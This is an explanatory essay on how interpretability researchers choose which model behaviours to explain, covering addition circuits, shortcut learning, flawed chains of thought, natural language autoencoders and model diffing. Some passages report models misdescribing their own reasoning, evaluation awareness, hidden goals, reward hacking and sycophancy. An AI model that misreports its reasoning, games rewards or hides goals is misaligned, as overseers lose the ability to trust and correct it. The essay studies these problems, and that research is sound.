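# Choosing which AI capabilities and behaviours to explain first

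## What researchers choose when they choose something to explain

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its abilities from data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. A large language model, a network trained to continue text, can translate, write software and do arithmetic, but researchers have explained only small parts of how it does these things. They therefore have to choose which abilities, oddities and failures to explain first. Before they can rank the candidates, they need to define what counts as one.

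### Four questions about one sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, outputs 95 when given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Explaining this can mean answering at least four questions: why the model gave this answer, why it can add at all, why it learned to add, and why language models make mistakes when the numbers get longer.

The single answer is the easiest to trace. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, followed the model's internal activity on this prompt and found two pathways running in parallel. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had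 got the answer, it described the schoolbook method (add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens), which does not match the activity they had traced.

That accounts for only one of the thousands of prompts that the ability to add covers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies the general ability in three smaller models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nine quantities describe fairly well how the models represent a number *a*: *a* itself, plus cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together they form a straight line combined with four circles, a shape the two researchers call a generalized helix. Each circle works like a clock dial, and adding *b* moves the hand forward from *a*'s position. For 36+59, the hands should stop at "odd",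 "multiple of five", "ends in 5" and "95".

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then swapped in a helix reconstruction of the right number and measured how far the correct answer's score recovered. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored the complete original activity and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve. This is good evidence that the helix matters, but weaker evidence about the exact procedure. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that the same three models rely on a collection of rules of thumb, each carried by particular neurons. The two accounts may overlap, since a table of last digits and a dial with ten marks compute the same thing. The swapping experiments also used only sums that the model got right, so the explanation doesn't cover GPT-J's 1,950 wrong answers.

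Why a model learned to add is a question about its training, and researchers have only clues to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the internal feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also becomes active in text that does not look like arithmetic. One example is a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement begins at minute 6, earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the next number is 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where counting from 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Ordinary text evidently contains many unstated sums, and being able to do them would help a network predict the next word. This is a plausible explanation of why the model learned to add, but testing it would require following the ability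 through training, because a finished model contains no record of how it developed.

The failure on longer numbers has drawn the most attention. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hundred addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except one that could run code. Two kinds of mistake account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were written in the wrong columns. In a "close carry" error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

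Digit misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model receives its digits. GPT-5 receives them in chunks of three, and it is more accurate when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three. Close carry errors seem to occur more independently of one another. If a sum has n columns where such an error can occur, each with probability p, the chance of avoiding them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum has about 15 such columns, so with an error rate of 1% per column, roughly 86% of these sums would have no close carry errors. The formula fits some models closely and others only roughly.

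Even a description as specific as "fails on longer numbers" covers several different patterns. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained on sums of up to N digits fail badly at N+1, and attributes this to the way networks encode the position of each piece of text. Bie and colleagues found a gradual but uneven decline in commercial models with much broader training. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that the errors of Google's Gemini Pro on plain addition followed no smooth curve until the prompt forced a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, so the model may use different methods at different lengths. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) shows that a small model can have every digit rule it needs and still fail when the same numbers appear in a different layout. A single score for "arithmetic generalization" would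 hide these differences.

### Behaviours, capabilities, phenomena, mechanisms

A *behaviour* is what people observe a system do on particular inputs, such as outputting 95 when given this sum. A *capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it does so in a given test. The conditions matter a lot. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro adds long numbers far better when it can run code.

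*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally defines a capability as present if a model's average score, taken over a range of questions and ways of asking them, stays significantly above a baseline and survives minor rewording. The researcher chooses the range and the baseline, so two people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether GPT-5 "can add". The paper also separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or intervention brings out, from absent ones, which need further training. One wrong answer is not enough to tell whether a capability is present, latent or absent, because the error may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the model's reply. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

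A *phenomenon* is a stable, repeatable pattern in behaviour or training, rather than a single data point. One example is GPT-5's better accuracy at every third length. A *mechanism* is the internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that together they produce or maintain a phenomenon. On this view, researchers begin the search for a mechanism by describing the phenomenon, and the widespread contrast between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" research is misleading.

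The *explanation target*, which philosophers call the explanandum, is what a researcher sets out to explain, stated precisely enough that an explanation could fail to fit it. "Claude can do maths" is too vague, but "GPT-J gets 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right" is precise enough. Because that target includes the sums GPT-J gets wrong, an explanation that covers only the right answers is incomplete.

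### Capacities and effects

Psychologists had to decide what to explain well before anyone studied the inside of a language model. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, the philosopher Robert Cummins attacks the old idea that to explain an event is to bring it under a general law. He argues that laws describe what happens but don't explain why. His example is the McGurk effect, in which people who watch a mouth form one consonant while hearing another tend to hear something like the consonant the mouth appears to make. The effect is well confirmed, but it doesn't explain the listener's experience because it only describes that experience in general terms. Psychologists have many such effects, and on Cummins's account each one needs explaining.

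Cummins holds that psychology's main targets are capacities (close to "capabilities" as defined above), such as seeing depth, learning a language and planning. Effects are secondary, and many are by-products of the way a system exercises a capacity. Cummins imagines two multiplying machines. One uses the usual school method, and the other adds repeatedly, so multiplying by 24 takes it twice as long as multiplying by 12. Both can multiply, but only the repeated adder shows this "linearity effect". Nobody would build a theory just to explain the timing, but an observer can use it to work out which method a machine uses.

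The findings on long addition fit this scheme well. GPT-5's pattern, which repeats at every third length, is of little interest in itself, but it suggests that the model reads digits in chunks. Bie and colleagues did not see the pattern in models that appear to read digits one at a time.

Cummins also separates explanation from prediction. People used tide tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the tables. Conversely, people understand how a leaf falls but cannot predict its path. By contrast, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. A tide table would not meet this definition because it involves no knowledge of mechanisms. Our understanding of the falling leaf might not meet it either, because it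 has no practical use, but Cummins would still count the leaf as understood. Researchers who rank targets differently disagree about, among other things, whether an explanation has to be useful.

van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, turned Cummins's distinction into a warning. Psychological science, they argue, spends so much of its energy on finding and confirming effects that it may lose sight of the capacities it set out to explain. They compare building theories from a collection of effects to writing novels by gathering sentences from random strings of letters. Most effects are irrelevant, and without a theory nobody can tell which ones matter. Their remedy borrows from the vision scientist David Marr, who asked of any capacity what function it computes, by what procedure, and in what physical machinery. They recommend starting with the function. For multiplication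 that is f(a, b) = ab, and only then does it make sense to compare procedures.

The warning applies only partly to language models. Psychologists already know that people can see depth, but with a language model it is often unclear whether a capacity exists and what exactly it is. For example, GPT-5's record on 80-digit numbers shows that the network computes a function that matches addition over only part of its range, so an investigator who looks for the procedure that computes f(a, b) = a + b has specified the wrong function. Williams and colleagues therefore give odd behaviour a larger role, since careful study of edge cases and failures can reveal new things to explain as well as test existing explanations. The part of the warning that still applies is that an effect is worth studying when someone can say which capacity it bears on.

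### The target before the method

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, the computer scientists Freiesleben and König (2023) make a similar complaint about their own field, explainable AI (XAI), which develops techniques for making models' decisions intelligible. They write that too many papers present a formalism, show some attractive pictures and beat rival techniques on a self-made benchmark without saying what the explanation is for. They want researchers to start with a purpose, which determines the target of the explanation, and then say what is supposed to explain that target and how the two are connected, preferably as cause and effect.

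Their best illustration is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for a decision to come out otherwise. The explanation "if you were younger" is useful to someone who suspects age discrimination, but not to someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time. The target also depends on what "prediction" refers to, which can mean the model's output, the real quantity that the output estimates, or some intermediate element of the model. For the sum, these are the text "95", the arithmetical fact, and the internal signal for "near 92".

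Freiesleben and König anticipate the reply that science can be its own purpose. They answer that as long as the field has no accepted definition of explanation, only a practical purpose connects a technique to the world. That is too strict for exploratory work. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tool to a microscope and defend open-ended case studies as a stage that young sciences go through. They came upon the addition feature in astronomical tables while browsing examples, and no one could have named that target in advance. The demand for a purpose is more convincing once someone claims to have explained something, because there must then be something definite that the explanation could have got wrong.

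### The tools

Researchers use a handful of methods to look inside models, and each suits some targets better than others.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect information in a model's internal activity. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) describes a probe for the remainders of numbers (their last digit, for example) in a model doing addition. The model's internal representation of numbers improved, but its accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Probes detect correlations, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

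A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Researchers can use it to test for causes, which they can't do with a probe. Lindsey and colleagues intervened in a similar way on a model writing a couplet. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green", the probabilities for the rhyming word changed.

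A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, many of which people can label. This helps because single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. The experimenter's settings affect how many features there are and how fine-grained they are. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one breakdown is the true one, and argue that the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to do.

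A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Attention heads, for example, are components that move information between positions in the text. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 17 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J produced 80% of the effect that all 448 had on addition.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output, with features as points and causal influences as lines. Lindsey and colleagues draw the graph from a more readable substitute for the original model, so it provides hypotheses about the original, which they test by intervening on that model. The first graphs did not show what determines which tokens attention heads attend to. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this work, adds this.

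A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Reading it takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals. But it can be an inaccurate account of what happens inside the model, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's later explanation about carrying the 1 was.

### Why researchers cannot explain everything

All of this takes skilled work. Lindsey and colleagues still had to sort features into meaningful groups by hand. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that Anthropic's researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* announcement repeats its chief executive's judgement that understanding of models lags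 far behind their capabilities.

Newer models also come out while researchers are still explaining older ones. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Kantamneni and Tegmark published their account of how it adds two small numbers in 2025. Researchers have to test how far such an account carries over to each newer model, and Gemini Pro's erratic errors suggest that it may not even carry over from short numbers to long ones within the same model.

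## How good performance hides what needs explaining

People are more likely to ask why a model got a long sum wrong than why it got a short one right. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 36+59, but it didn't use the method it described afterwards. A correct answer can hide reliance on a cue that has little to do with the task, reasoning that doesn't support the conclusion, or an internal method that fails when the task changes.

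### The horse and the copyright tag

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. People asked him questions and he tapped out the answers with his hoof. A commission of experts investigated his performance and apparently confirmed it.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the person asking the question knew the answer. A horse that can add should do equally well either way, because the sum is no harder. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, so he must have been getting it from the questioner. He was responding to slight changes in the person's posture. A horse that keeps tapping until the person in front of him moves will stop at the right number without knowing anything about numbers. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) note in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that Hans's owner gave the cues unconsciously.

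More correct answers would not have shown whether the horse was adding or watching people, since either could produce them. Pfungst's test worked because the two explanations predicted different results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) retells the story as a precedent for a problem with a recent interpretability method that describes a model's internal activity in English.

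*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in machine learning. An image classifier, a network that names what a photograph shows, recognised horses almost perfectly. But many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag, and the classifier was relying on the tag instead of the animal. Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the test score did not reveal this because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs.

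The tag was a *shortcut*, a cue that lets a model answer a test correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes another, in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It also cites recent work showing that some networks that learn without labels group images by irrelevant features, such as embedded text logos.

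A network's shortcut can be harder to find than Hans's was. Apart from the sum itself, Hans's only obvious source of information was the person asking. A photograph contains many details that might correlate with the right label, and a researcher repeating Pfungst's test has to work out which one to remove.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Language models can write out their reasoning, which seems to offer a more direct check. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 examples of this written reasoning and checked the steps as well as the answers. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

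In one of Advani's illustrations, the model answers the question "What is 15% of 80?" It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, works this out as 12, and gives 12 as the answer. The answer is right, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. The two mistakes cancel out, which suggests that something other than the written calculation produced the 12.

The traces came from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, working on mathematical word problems, science questions, and questions whose answers combine several facts. Three other language models scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and the majority decided the score. Advani counted a trace as flawed if the average score of its steps fell below 0.8. On a sample of 500 steps, the judges' agreement was 0.657, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

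This rule treats short and long traces differently. A two-step trace with one partly flawed step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a ten-step trace with one completely wrong step scores 0.9 and passes, even if every later step depends on the mistake. The percentages therefore reflect how many steps a model writes as well as how well it reasons. They also vary a lot across tasks and models, from 44.3% for Mistral-7B on the word problems to 83.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B on the questions that combine facts. The study tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so we can't assume its figures apply to the much larger systems most people use.

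It is also unclear whether the flaws are in the model's method or only in its written account of that method. Šekrst and Geld point to experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or inserted errors into it, and the model often gave the same answer. In those cases the answer did not depend on the written steps. A bad trace with a good answer could come from a sound internal method that the model describes badly, from a memorised answer, or, on a multiple-choice question, from a lucky guess. Advani's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a reader who takes the written steps as the model's method will often be explaining a process that did not happen.

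Prompts that told the models to critique their reasoning or verify each step lowered their scores in 78% of the conditions tested. Advani attributes this to small models producing text that looks like reflection while introducing new errors.

### One skull, two networks

Budding imagines a network that tells cats from dogs. It might use ear shape (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) or pupil shape (slitted for cats, round for dogs). Testing it on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule fits its behaviour. But two networks that work differently inside can still give the same output for every possible input, in which case no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

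Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a pair of networks like this. Each network draws a skull by taking a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, which shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also draw each internal unit's activity as a picture to see how the network builds up the skull.

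The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, without any target in mind. For the second, the researchers started a network with an equivalent architecture from random weights and trained it to copy the first network's skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The skulls that the two networks produce look identical.

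The bred network is orderly inside. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network is disorganised, and the two sides of the image become symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network sometimes opens the mouth or makes the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distort the image in ways that make no sense as changes to a face.

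Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. The researchers hypothesise that standard training produces this in large models as well.

The evidence from the skulls is convincing. The researchers considered whether the disorder might come from looking at the units in the wrong combination, but they still found it when they viewed the network in other ways. They also released every weight change, including those they had not selected for the paper.

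The evidence from language models is weaker. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. When the researchers asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two questions. That may be true, but a single counting procedure could also fail on the second question if its input represented the list less accurately. GPT-4 gets both questions right, and the researchers admit that this could mean either that the model now has one general procedure or that more data has hidden the remaining flaws.

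A later example has a confound. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but not the words in the same positions in the sentence "I am coming for tomorrow that way." Replacing "I" while keeping "am" produces bad grammar, so in the second task the instruction conflicts with the model's habit of writing correct English. Animal psychologists have made this kind of mistake. Voudouris and colleagues describe experiments that seemed to show that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, but the moving container used in the test was distracting them.

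### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits and could predict where the planets would be. Newton later found laws that explain the orbits and also apply to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns such laws.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets in each at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

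Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the network further to predict this force. If it had been using masses and distances to predict orbits, it should have learned to do this from a few examples. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

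They then repeated the exercise on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's predictions followed. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which makes no physical sense. When applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

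That comparison slightly favours the second model. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the transformer had little chance of inferring the planet's mass from its positions. But this does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the transformer could have calculated from the coordinates it received. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no law. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the transformer had no stable law of force, but weaker evidence that it had five different ones.

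Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on Othello, a board game played by placing pieces on a grid. The models' preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time. To test whether the models tracked the board, the researchers gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the models on a few labelled examples and checked the labels they gave to other games. Two games can reach the same board by different moves, and a model that tracks the board should give them the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.703, while a transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.708. Four other types of network improved on this measure after training on Othello, but all five types, including the transformer, got worse at telling different boards apart.

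The researchers then trained a model to draw the board, and its mistakes suggested why. The boards it drew were often wrong, but they often allowed the same moves as the real board. The model had kept enough information about the board to choose a legal move, which was all its original training required.

### When a shortcut needs no repair

If a network predicts orbits almost perfectly and is used for nothing else, it may not need a law of force. Kumar and colleagues raise the same objection to their own work, saying that how the network draws a skull may not matter as long as the skull looks right.

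Claude's method of adding shows how good this reply can be. Kumar and colleagues list it as an example of a model using a collection of rules of thumb instead of a proper algorithm. But the method, which combines an estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart. For 36+59, the estimate was 92, which is off by 3. As long as the estimates stay that close, there is nothing to fix. With 80-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within 5 of the sum, and a model that relied on these two pathways alone would nearly always fail.

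We can state that condition only because researchers traced the method. Users of the horse classifier had no reason to check their own photographs for copyright tags, because they did not know the tags mattered. To say that a shortcut works wherever people use a system, someone has to know either what the shortcut is or how well the system performs under realistic conditions.

The second option often takes less work. Biecek and Samek rank tests by how far the test data differs from the training data. The easiest tests reuse the training data, and the next hold back part of the same collection, which is the kind of test the horse classifier passed. Harder ones use data from a different period, region or device. In the hardest, someone deliberately searches for failures, first with limited access to the model's internal structure and then with full access. Testing the horse classifier on photographs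 from another source could have revealed its weakness even if nobody knew about the tag. For a system with one job in known conditions, good results on tests like these are a sensible reason to leave a shortcut alone. A general-purpose language model is a harder case because nobody can list everything people will use it for.

The reply also assumes that the system stays as it is, but developers keep retraining their models. Lehman and Stanley (2026), who had both worked on the skull comparison, tested whether hidden disorder matters during retraining in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They retrained networks on only the skull's mouth, moving it gradually from closed to open and back 30 times, and then looked at the rest of the face. It stayed intact in the bred network, but in the conventionally trained network it got steadily worse and stray colours appeared.

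They explain this with a much simpler example, the V-shaped function y = |x|. A network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with a single weight k setting the slope of both arms, so that y = k|x|. Retraining on positive numbers alone can then change the negative side to match. Networks that learned the V from examples had no such link between the arms, and their answers for negative numbers deteriorated much faster.

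The advantage appeared only when the slope changed in small steps, and the orderly network lost it when the new material did not fit its structure. When the researchers painted an X on one side of the skull, every network forgot. Most of the retraining pictures also came from the bred networks, which may have made them easier for those networks to learn. To address this, the researchers had an image-editing model draw a new open mouth and a smaller nose. The bred skull network still forgot less, but not all the other pictures made this way worked as well.

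These experiments suggest that hidden differences can cause harm in systems that developers keep changing. Researchers don't yet know how much such differences matter in language models. Each skull network draws only one picture, and researchers have no general method for building orderly networks, so they have no orderly language model to compare with an ordinary one.

### Familiar abilities

People also overlook these questions because competent behaviour looks ordinary. In *Language and Mind* (1968), Noam Chomsky argued that speaking and understanding language are so familiar that people lose sight of the need to explain them, and that when they do look for an explanation, they expect to find it near the surface. In the 1990s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby described a similar problem as "instinct blindness". They argued that the mental machinery behind abilities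 such as seeing and speaking works so smoothly that people don't notice it, and so psychologists neglect some of the most complicated things the mind does.

The resemblance between a language model's writing and human writing can mislead readers. They tend to assume that the model uses human methods, such as carrying the 1 when adding, and that its abilities go together as they do in people. A person who can count pencils and pens can also count chickens and ducks, so few people would think to test a model on both.

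The argument is a good reason to think that successes need explaining, but it gives little help in choosing among them because it applies equally to everything a model does well.

### Descriptions that pass the test without explaining

Fluent writing can make an explanation look finished too. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which describes a model's internal activity in English. It uses two modified copies of the model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation, the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one point in a text, and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor estimates the original numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original.

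The usual score is 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation and E the average over many cases. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8. Šekrst and Geld argue that even a much higher score would not show that the descriptions are true. The score measures how much of the activation the reconstructor recovers, not whether the description correctly explains what the activation does.

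For example, a description might say that a state becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it. The second part says what the state is for. If someone deleted the second part, or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the edit changed the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim was true.

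Interventions provide a better test. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have changed it.

Some of Anthropic's own results support the criticism. Its researchers removed individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated false ones. All of these claims were about what the model had been reading, not what it was doing with that text. As training continued, the descriptions included invented details at about the same rate.

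Anthropic's researchers do not treat a good reconstruction as proof, however. They advise people to look for recurring themes in the descriptions and to confirm them by other means. Descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and the researchers traced the problem to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another case, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of how the model planned a rhyme, and used the resulting difference in the reconstructed activation to steer the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words in the descriptions identify states that affect the output, but point out that the steering showed this, not the reconstruction score.

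Their case rests on argument and idealised examples. They ran no experiment to measure how often a false account of a state's purpose scores as well as a true one, so the size of the problem is unknown. They argue more convincingly that the problem matters when auditors suspect a model of hiding its goals, because that is when auditors most want such descriptions and have the least to check them against. The same difficulty affects evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a state that seems to represent it might only track whether a prompt looks artificial.

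Šekrst and Geld propose a check that builds on the rhyming experiment. A researcher would rewrite the part of a description about a state's purpose and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is not evidence for that part. If it changes, the researcher can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and see whether it behaves as predicted from the description. They would label a claim a hypothesis until it has passed.

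## How researchers find behaviours nobody planned to test

Researchers can rank only the behaviours they know about, and a list taken from existing tests contains only those the test designers thought of. Such a list would not have included the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag. To find behaviours that nobody has named, researchers search training records, internal activity and staged conversations. Every kind of search misses some behaviours, and researchers can't rank the ones that all of them miss.

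### Reading training transcripts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Each attempt leaves a transcript, so developers already have a record of much of what their models do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used language models to search transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for weird behaviour, and found unusual displays of emotion, evaluation awareness and other oddities.

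If reinforcement learning strengthened a behaviour, that behaviour probably occurred in at least some of the reinforcement learning transcripts. But a model also acquires behaviours earlier, when it learns to continue ordinary text in pretraining and to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. In an informal update, Google DeepMind reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from those two stages. Behaviours acquired there appear in the reinforcement learning transcripts only if a training task happens to provoke them.

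Graders also raise false alarms. For the same update, the team ran them on Gemini's reasoning and replies to 50,000 user prompts from AI Studio, Google's site for developers. The team warns that many of the positives are probably false, so someone still has to read the flagged transcripts before a behaviour goes on the list.

### Features nobody named in advance

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find features in a model's internal activity without deciding in advance what to look for. The autoencoder rebuilds an activation *x* as *a*(*x*)*W* + *b*, where *a*(*x*) lists how active each feature is and each row of *W* is one feature's direction. People or other models then label each feature from the text that activates it.

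*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes features that become active almost exclusively on names the model can recall facts about, and others that do so on names it can't. When the researchers strengthened a "known" feature while asking about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent an answer. Instead of asking why models make things up, researchers can now ask the much more precise questions of how a model comes to classify a name as known, and what happens when it does so wrongly. The search wasn't entirely open-ended, because the researchers already had this distinction in mind when they compared known and unknown names to find the features.

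*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. Sparse autoencoders have often done worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept the researcher has already chosen, such as dishonesty. They have a better record when the researcher wants to find out which concepts matter in a set of data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team agrees that sparse autoencoders are good for discovery, even though it has cut back its own research on them.

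The method can also help with models whose internals researchers can't see. Google DeepMind describes how Jiang and colleagues fed the replies of several commercial models into an open model and applied sparse autoencoders to the open model's activity. They found that xAI's Grok-4 was unusually cautious. Researchers still have to work out what behaviour a feature reflects. A feature for "regulation", for example, shows that the subject came up, but not what the model does about it.

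### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Researchers can narrow the search by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning and looking only at what changed, a method called *model diffing*. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

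In one version, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. A new feature might reflect the change in the model or only the new text it was given. To tell which, researchers can train the autoencoder on the original model and then retrain it in stages, with different combinations of the two models and the two sets of data.

Another version uses only the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The list helps identify what the training changed. On an existing test for hidden objectives, this method did significantly better than an earlier one. It also succeeded in harder cases where the earlier method failed.

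A method can find real differences between two models and still miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a method based on sparse autoencoders with one that uses an ordinary language model. Both methods found that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice, but they missed that a fine-tuned Gemma model responded as if its users were women. They instead reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as less clearly structured explanations, and a researcher who relied on that list would have prioritised the wrong behaviours. Both methods also found differences that nobody had planted or documented between the preview and stable releases of a Gemini model.

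Comparing models before and after training can change what researchers think the training did. Google DeepMind describes a study it supervised that compared models before and after they learned to reason at length. The models differed mainly in a few habits, such as backtracking. The earlier models could already backtrack if researchers forced them to write a word like "wait", but they were poor at judging when to do so. The behaviour to explain is then how a model decides when to use an ability it already had.

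Diffing can't reveal anything that both versions share. If most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties predate reinforcement learning, comparing the model before and after that stage will miss most of them. Diffing also requires access to the earlier version.

### Models that invent the tests

Researchers can have a model write new tasks instead of searching existing material. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) calls the model that writes the tasks the "scientist" and the model that attempts them the "subject". The same model can do both.

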